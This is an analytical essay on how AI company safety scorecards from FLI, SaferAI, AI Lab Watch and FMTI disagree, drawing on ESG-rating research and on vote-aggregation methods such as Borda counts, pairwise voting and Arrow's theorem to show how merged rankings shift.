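Credit ratings are easier to test than safety ratings, because borrowers default often enough to show whether an agency's grades track risk. The Basel Committee requires agencies to publish the default rate for each grade. A document from the BIS, which hosts the committee, proposes benchmarks for default rates over three years. If too many borrowers with a certain grade default, supervisors can treat that agency's grade as a sign of higher risk, unless they think the cause is temporary.

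AI scorecards cover too few companies to test in the same way whether their ratings predict severe accidents. Suppose highly rated companies have a 1% chance of a severe accident each year and poorly rated ones have a 3% chance. A credit rating agency with 1,000 borrowers in each group and the same probabilities of default would expect about 10 defaults among the highly rated borrowers and 30 among the poorly rated ones within a year. With four AI companies in each group, there is an 85% chance of no severe accident in a given year and a 44% chance of none in five years. A single accident would be only weak evidence about whether the ratings were right.

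Raters also need to agree on what counts as a failure. A missed debt payment is usually easy to identify, but experts can disagree about whether an AI company caused a harm or just failed to prevent it. Serious harm might appear years after a model's release, when the company's practices and grade may have changed.

Scorecard makers could test their ratings on smaller, more frequent events, such as security breaches, successful jailbreaks and broken commitments. They would have to publish their predictions first and check them against outside evidence, since companies with better monitoring may report more incidents. If companies with high grades had fewer of these problems in the following year, readers would have some reason to trust the grades. But a company that handles common failures well may still be unprepared for a rare catastrophe.

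## Why scorecards disagree and what happens when they are merged

Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at about 0.99, while ESG ratings agree far less. AI scorecards are more like ESG ratings, because raters must first decide what good performance means.

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six ESG agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies in 2014, along with all 709 indicators behind those ratings. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. A company in one agency's top tenth could be rated below average by another.

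### Scope, measurement and weight

Two ratings of the same company can differ for three reasons:

- Scope: one agency covers a subject, such as lobbying, that the other leaves out.
- Measurement: both cover the same subject but assess it differently. One might judge labour practices by staff turnover and the other by court cases.
- Weight: both cover the subject, but one gives it more influence on the total.

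To separate these causes, Berg and colleagues sorted the indicators into 64 categories, such as water or product safety, and averaged each agency's indicators within a category. They estimated each agency's weights by finding those that best reproduced its published ratings. The estimated weights explained 79% to 99% of the variation in those ratings.

For a category j that both agencies cover, let aⱼ and bⱼ be their scores, uⱼ and vⱼ their own weights, and wⱼ a common weight estimated from both agencies together. The difference between their ratings then has three parts:

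scope = (weighted scores in categories only the first covers) − (the same for the second)

measurement = sum of wⱼ(aⱼ − bⱼ)

weight = sum of (uⱼ − wⱼ)aⱼ − (vⱼ − wⱼ)bⱼ

The researchers measured each part's share of the variance of the difference across all 924 companies. A share can be negative when one part tends to cancel another.

| Pair of agencies | Scope | Measurement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
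| Average of all 15 pairs | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| KLD and MSCI | 81% | 17% | 3% |
| Moody's ESG and Refinitiv | 19% | 79% | 2% |
| Sustainalytics and Refinitiv | 12% | 66% | 22% |

KLD and MSCI belong to the same company and probably use similar data, so they differ mainly in what they cover. Most other pairs of agencies disagree more about the facts than about what matters. Agencies' scores had a correlation of only 0.59 even on whether the same person is both chair and chief executive, which is public information. Two agencies' scores on lobbying were negatively correlated.

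Weights can still change a ranking, even though they account for only a small share of the disagreement between scorecards. That share is an average over hundreds of companies, many of which have scores that are far apart. Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly level in SaferAI's ratings, so a modest change in its weights is enough to swap them.

The split also depends on how broadly the researchers define their categories. If they had matched only identical indicators, they would have attributed all of the disagreement to scope. With 26 broader categories, measurement's share rose to 60%. Under a different statistical method, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weights still mattered little.

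Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect within agencies, which they call the "rater effect". It explained about 15% of the variation in category scores after accounting for the company and the category. One possible cause is that each analyst handles whole companies instead of single subjects. Another is a rule that denies a good score to any company that leaves a question unanswered.

### Why Meta beats Google DeepMind on one scorecard

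In SaferAI's December 2025 ratings, Meta is just ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%. The paper contrasts this with AI Lab Watch, which had given Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and notes that FLI also rates Google DeepMind higher than Meta.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to SaferAI's focus on explicit commitments in safety frameworks. The other scorecards also count safety research and model cards. They found that Meta's framework contained clearer commitments to risk modeling and to monitoring its systems after release, while Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

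Their main explanation is therefore scope. The category scores in the July 2025 copy of AI Lab Watch make it possible to check. Multiplying the gap in each category by its weight shows where Google DeepMind's lead of about 16 points came from:

| Category | Google DeepMind | Meta | Contribution to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 29% | 1% | 7.6 points |
| Boosting safety research | 56% | 28% | 3.9 points |
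| Planning | 26% | 0% | 1.6 points |
| Scheming risk prevention | 8% | 2% | 1.3 points |
| Sharing of risk information | 13% | 0% | 1.0 point |
| Preparation for extreme security | 5% | 0% | 0.6 points |
| Misuse prevention | 4% | 0% | 0.5 points |

Safety research is clearly a difference in scope, because SaferAI doesn't count it. Risk assessment, which accounts for almost half of the lead, is harder to classify. Both scorecards cover it, but AI Lab Watch credited companies for tests they had run, while SaferAI credits them for tests they commit to running. Under Berg and colleagues' definitions, this could count as a difference in measurement. Weights did not cause AI Lab Watch's result, since Google DeepMind was ahead in every category.

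FLI's safety frameworks domain offers a better test, because it borrows SaferAI's indicators and so has the same scope. If scope were the whole explanation, FLI's reviewers should also have put Meta slightly ahead. They never have in the last three editions:

| FLI edition | Google DeepMind's framework | Meta's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | D+ | D+ |
| Winter 2025 | C+ | D+ |
| Summer 2026 | C | C- |

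In the winter edition, published in the same month as SaferAI's paper, the gap was a full grade point. Scope cannot explain that gap, so the reviewers must have judged the same subjects differently or given them different weights. Their comments from 2026 support both possibilities. The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers praised Meta's threat modelling, as SaferAI had, but thought its framework inadequate on chemical and biological risks. They credited Google DeepMind for matching security measures to levels of danger. The reviewers' weights are private, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap comes from different judgments and how much from different weights.

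So scope explains much of the disagreement with AI Lab Watch, but not the disagreement with FLI over frameworks. A few borderline scores could also reverse the one-point difference in SaferAI's ratings.

### Merging four scorecards in three ways

Together, the four scorecards cover 20 companies, but only five companies appear in all four. The table below merges the results for those five. It uses FLI's winter 2025 scores, which are the closest in date to the other three scorecards. FMTI assesses Google as a whole, not just Google DeepMind.

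| Company | FLI | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch | FMTI | Average standardised score | Borda points | Pairwise results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 34 | 27 | 46 | 1.26 | 16 | 4 wins |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 33 | 17 | 35 | 0.56 | 10 | 2 wins, 1 tie |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 20 | 21 | 41 | 0.27 | 9 | 2 wins, 1 tie |
| Meta | 1.10 | 21 | 5 | 31 | −0.75 | 4 | 1 win |
| xAI | 1.17 | 16 | 3 | 14 | −1.34 | 1 | 0 wins |

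The standardised scores use the average and standard deviation of these five companies' scores on each scorecard. Averaging the standardised scores puts OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind by 0.29. Almost all of this lead comes from SaferAI, where OpenAI scores 13 points higher. Google DeepMind scores higher on AI Lab Watch and FMTI, but by smaller margins.

The Borda count uses only ranks. A company gets one point from each scorecard for every company ranked below it. OpenAI's 13-point lead over Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings becomes a two-point lead, because only Meta ranks between them, and OpenAI's total lead shrinks to one point.

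Pairwise voting, which the Marquis de Condorcet proposed in the same period, compares companies two at a time, and the one that more scorecards rank higher wins. Anthropic beats every other company by four votes to none. OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie at two votes each, since FLI and SaferAI rank OpenAI higher while AI Lab Watch and FMTI rank Google DeepMind higher. Google DeepMind beats Meta by three to one, and Meta beats xAI by the same margin.

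John Kemeny's 1959 method selects the complete ranking that contradicts the fewest of these votes. Five companies and four scorecards give 40 votes. Two rankings tie for the fewest contradictions, with four each, and they differ only in whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind comes second, so this method can't separate the two companies either.

The three approaches agree on everything except second place. Using FLI's July 2026 scores would not change that, although FLI would then place Meta above xAI, as the other scorecards do. Second place depends on whether the size of a lead should count. If the 13-point lead in SaferAI's scores reflects a large difference in quality, counting votes discards useful information. But if it mostly reflects how SaferAI built its scale, averaging the scores gives that scorecard too much influence.

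### How other companies affect the result

Rescaling scorecards before merging them also lets one company's score affect another's, and IBM's 95 points in FMTI are a good example. Suppose a reader merges SaferAI's ratings with FMTI by min-max scaling each of them from 0 to 100. IBM sets the top of the transparency scale. Without IBM, Writer's 72 points would become the new top, and the scores below it would spread out:

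| Company | Points in FMTI | Rescaled with IBM | Rescaled without IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 40 | 55 |
| Google | 41 | 33 | 47 |
| Amazon | 39 | 31 | 43 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 26 | 36 |
| Meta | 31 | 21 | 29 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | 0 |

xAI stays at 0 only because it shares the lowest score. If the reader standardised the scores instead, dropping IBM would change xAI's score too. Google would go from almost exactly average to 0.27 standard deviations above average without disclosing anything new.

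The wider spread gives FMTI more influence on the merged result. Meta has 50 points on SaferAI's rescaled ratings and Amazon has 38. Meta's overall average is 35.5 and Amazon's is 34.7 with IBM in the sample, but Amazon leads by 40.8 to 39.7 without it. Including IBM, which SaferAI does not rate, therefore changes which of the two ranks higher. The merged table above avoids this problem by standardising over the five shared companies, but removing one of them would change its scores.

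Borda counts have a similar weakness. OpenAI's one-point lead over Google DeepMind depends on Meta, which ranks between them in SaferAI's ratings. Without Meta, the two would tie at six points.

Adding Amazon could reverse the order of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, even if no scorecard changed its ratings of those two companies. SaferAI rates Amazon below both, and FMTI rates it below Google but above OpenAI. FLI and AI Lab Watch did not rate Amazon. If they had placed it below both companies, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would tie with 13 points each. If AI Lab Watch had instead given Amazon 19%, between the two, Google DeepMind would lead by 13 to 12.

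### What Arrow's theorem forbids

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s that this kind of problem is hard to avoid. With at least three companies and two scorecards, no method of merging rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete and consistent ranking from any possible set of rankings.
- If every scorecard ranks one company above another, the merged ranking does too.
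- The merged order of two companies depends only on how the scorecards order those two.
- No single scorecard always determines the result.

The Borda count breaks the condition about two companies, as the Amazon example shows. Pairwise voting meets that condition but can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose three scorecards rank companies A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so no company comes first.

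Arrow's theorem means that any method of merging rankings will break at least one condition for some possible set of rankings, but not every merge will go wrong. All four scorecards here agree on seven of the ten pairs, and pairwise voting produces no cycle.

The theorem also applies only to methods that use ranks. If all scorecards used the same scale, a plain average of their scores would meet all four conditions. Company A's lead over company B would depend only on their own scores, not on those of IBM or Amazon.

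But Amartya Sen later showed that, even with scores, the impossibility returns if one scorecard's units can't be compared with another's. To merge the scorecards, someone has to decide how many of SaferAI's percentage points are worth one of FLI's grade points.

A simple way to merge scorecards is to convert every score into a percentage of its scorecard's maximum and average the results. OpenAI's FLI score of 2.31 out of 4.3, for example, becomes 54%. The averages are 42% for Anthropic, 35% for OpenAI, 33% for Google DeepMind, 21% for Meta and 15% for xAI. Adding or removing a company would not change the others' averages.

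The conversion is stable but hard to justify. SaferAI's standard is so demanding that a score of 50% on it may be a greater achievement than half of FLI's maximum. If SaferAI's scores counted only a third as much as each of the others, Google DeepMind would move slightly ahead of OpenAI. The order of these two companies therefore depends on how much a point on one scorecard is worth on another, which nobody has established.

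### How much evidence the scorecards share

All these methods treat the four scorecards as separate votes, but FLI's index overlaps with two of the others. Its safety frameworks domain, which draws on SaferAI's material, makes up one sixth of the total score. AI Lab Watch's research record feeds into one of the four indicators for existential safety. If reviewers weighted those four equally, that indicator would make up another 1/24 of the total, and about a fifth of FLI's score would rest partly on material from the other two scorecards.

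SaferAI's judgments may have influenced FLI's reviewers, although FLI's staff add newer research and the reviewers assign the grades themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), an evidence sheet from the summer 2025 edition, lists weighted criteria with percentage scores that appear to be SaferAI's. Anthropic has 48% for risk governance, OpenAI 38%, xAI 23%, Google DeepMind 16% and Meta 15%. A reviewer who sees these scores before grading may give similar grades, even when free to disagree.

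The scorecards also rely on many of the same company documents, so an exaggeration in one model card can raise a company's score on several scorecards, and averaging those scores will not remove the error.

Across the five shared companies, correlations between pairs of scorecards range from 0.68 to 0.96, with the highest between FLI and AI Lab Watch. These correlations are higher than those between ESG agencies, but five companies are too few to conclude much. Most of the correlation comes from Anthropic ranking at the top and xAI near the bottom, which may reflect real differences between the companies as well as scorecards using the same evidence.

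One way to test how much double counting matters is to leave a scorecard out. The table shows who ranks higher, OpenAI or Google DeepMind:

| Scorecards merged | Average standardised score | Borda points | Pairwise vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | OpenAI, by 0.29 | OpenAI, 10 to 9 | Tie, 2 to 2 |
| Without FLI | OpenAI, by 0.27 | Tie, 7 to 7 | Google DeepMind, 2 to 1 |
| Without FMTI | OpenAI, by 0.57 | OpenAI, 8 to 6 | OpenAI, 2 to 1 |

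Leaving FLI out avoids its overlap with SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, but also discards the four fifths of its score that do not draw on their material. Removing only the overlapping parts would be better. In the winter edition, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had a C+ for their safety frameworks, so removing that domain would still leave OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind in FLI's index. The overlap therefore does not explain why FLI ranks OpenAI higher.

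Leaving FMTI out is reasonable because a reader who wants to know which company is safer might not want to give disclosure a quarter of the weight.

### When merging makes sense

Merging can help when several ratings are imperfect measures of the same thing. The ESG data provide some support for this. Berg and colleagues found that the average correlation between agencies' scores was 0.36 for water and 0.38 for energy, but 0.53 for the whole environmental dimension. Some of the disagreements cancelled out when agencies combined the categories.

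A later paper, *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns* (Berg, Koelbel and colleagues, 2022), treats ESG ratings as noisy measures of companies' true performance. To estimate how that performance affects stock returns, it corrects for the noise in one agency's ratings using ratings from other agencies. An economist can learn more this way than from any single agency's ratings, provided the agencies do not all make the same errors.

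AI scorecards fit this description less well because they mostly address different questions. SaferAI's has a narrow focus on written commitments, while FLI's covers safety practices broadly. Stelling and colleagues also describe the assessments as complementary rather than contradictory. Google DeepMind can publish valuable safety research and still have a framework with weak commitments, and a merged score would hide that difference.

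A merged ranking also leaves out most companies if it includes only the five that all four scorecards cover. It then excludes every Chinese company, as well as G42, which came third in SaferAI's ratings, and IBM, which came first in FMTI. Filling in the missing scores would require guessing how raters would judge companies they have not examined.

Berg and colleagues say that researchers who want to know how the market as a whole sees a company can combine several ESG ratings. For measuring a particular quality, they recommend choosing a suitable rating and explaining the choice, or using data on a narrower subject. The same advice works for AI companies. A regulator deciding whether companies' promises are specific enough to enforce should start with SaferAI's ratings. A researcher who needs information about training data should look at FMTI. A hospital choosing a chatbot would learn more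 from FLI's evidence on current harms than from either of those sources.

Merging scorecards is most useful for a single question, such as whether a company gives outside testers enough access. Two teams could score that question separately, check any wide disagreement for factual errors, and then average the results.

Raters could also test their methods on a shared set of verified facts. *Toward Trustworthy Evaluation of Sustainability Rating Methodologies* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes building such benchmarks for ESG ratings with the help of language models and human experts. For AI companies, the set might include which tests a company ran before a release and when it published the results. This would expose measurement errors while leaving raters free to choose their own scope and weights.

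Requiring all raters to use one method would go too far. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose this for ESG ratings because it would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate, and would discourage research into better ones. These risks are at least as great for AI safety, where raters are still working out what to measure. With separate scorecards, a company that tailors its documents to one method gains less on the others.
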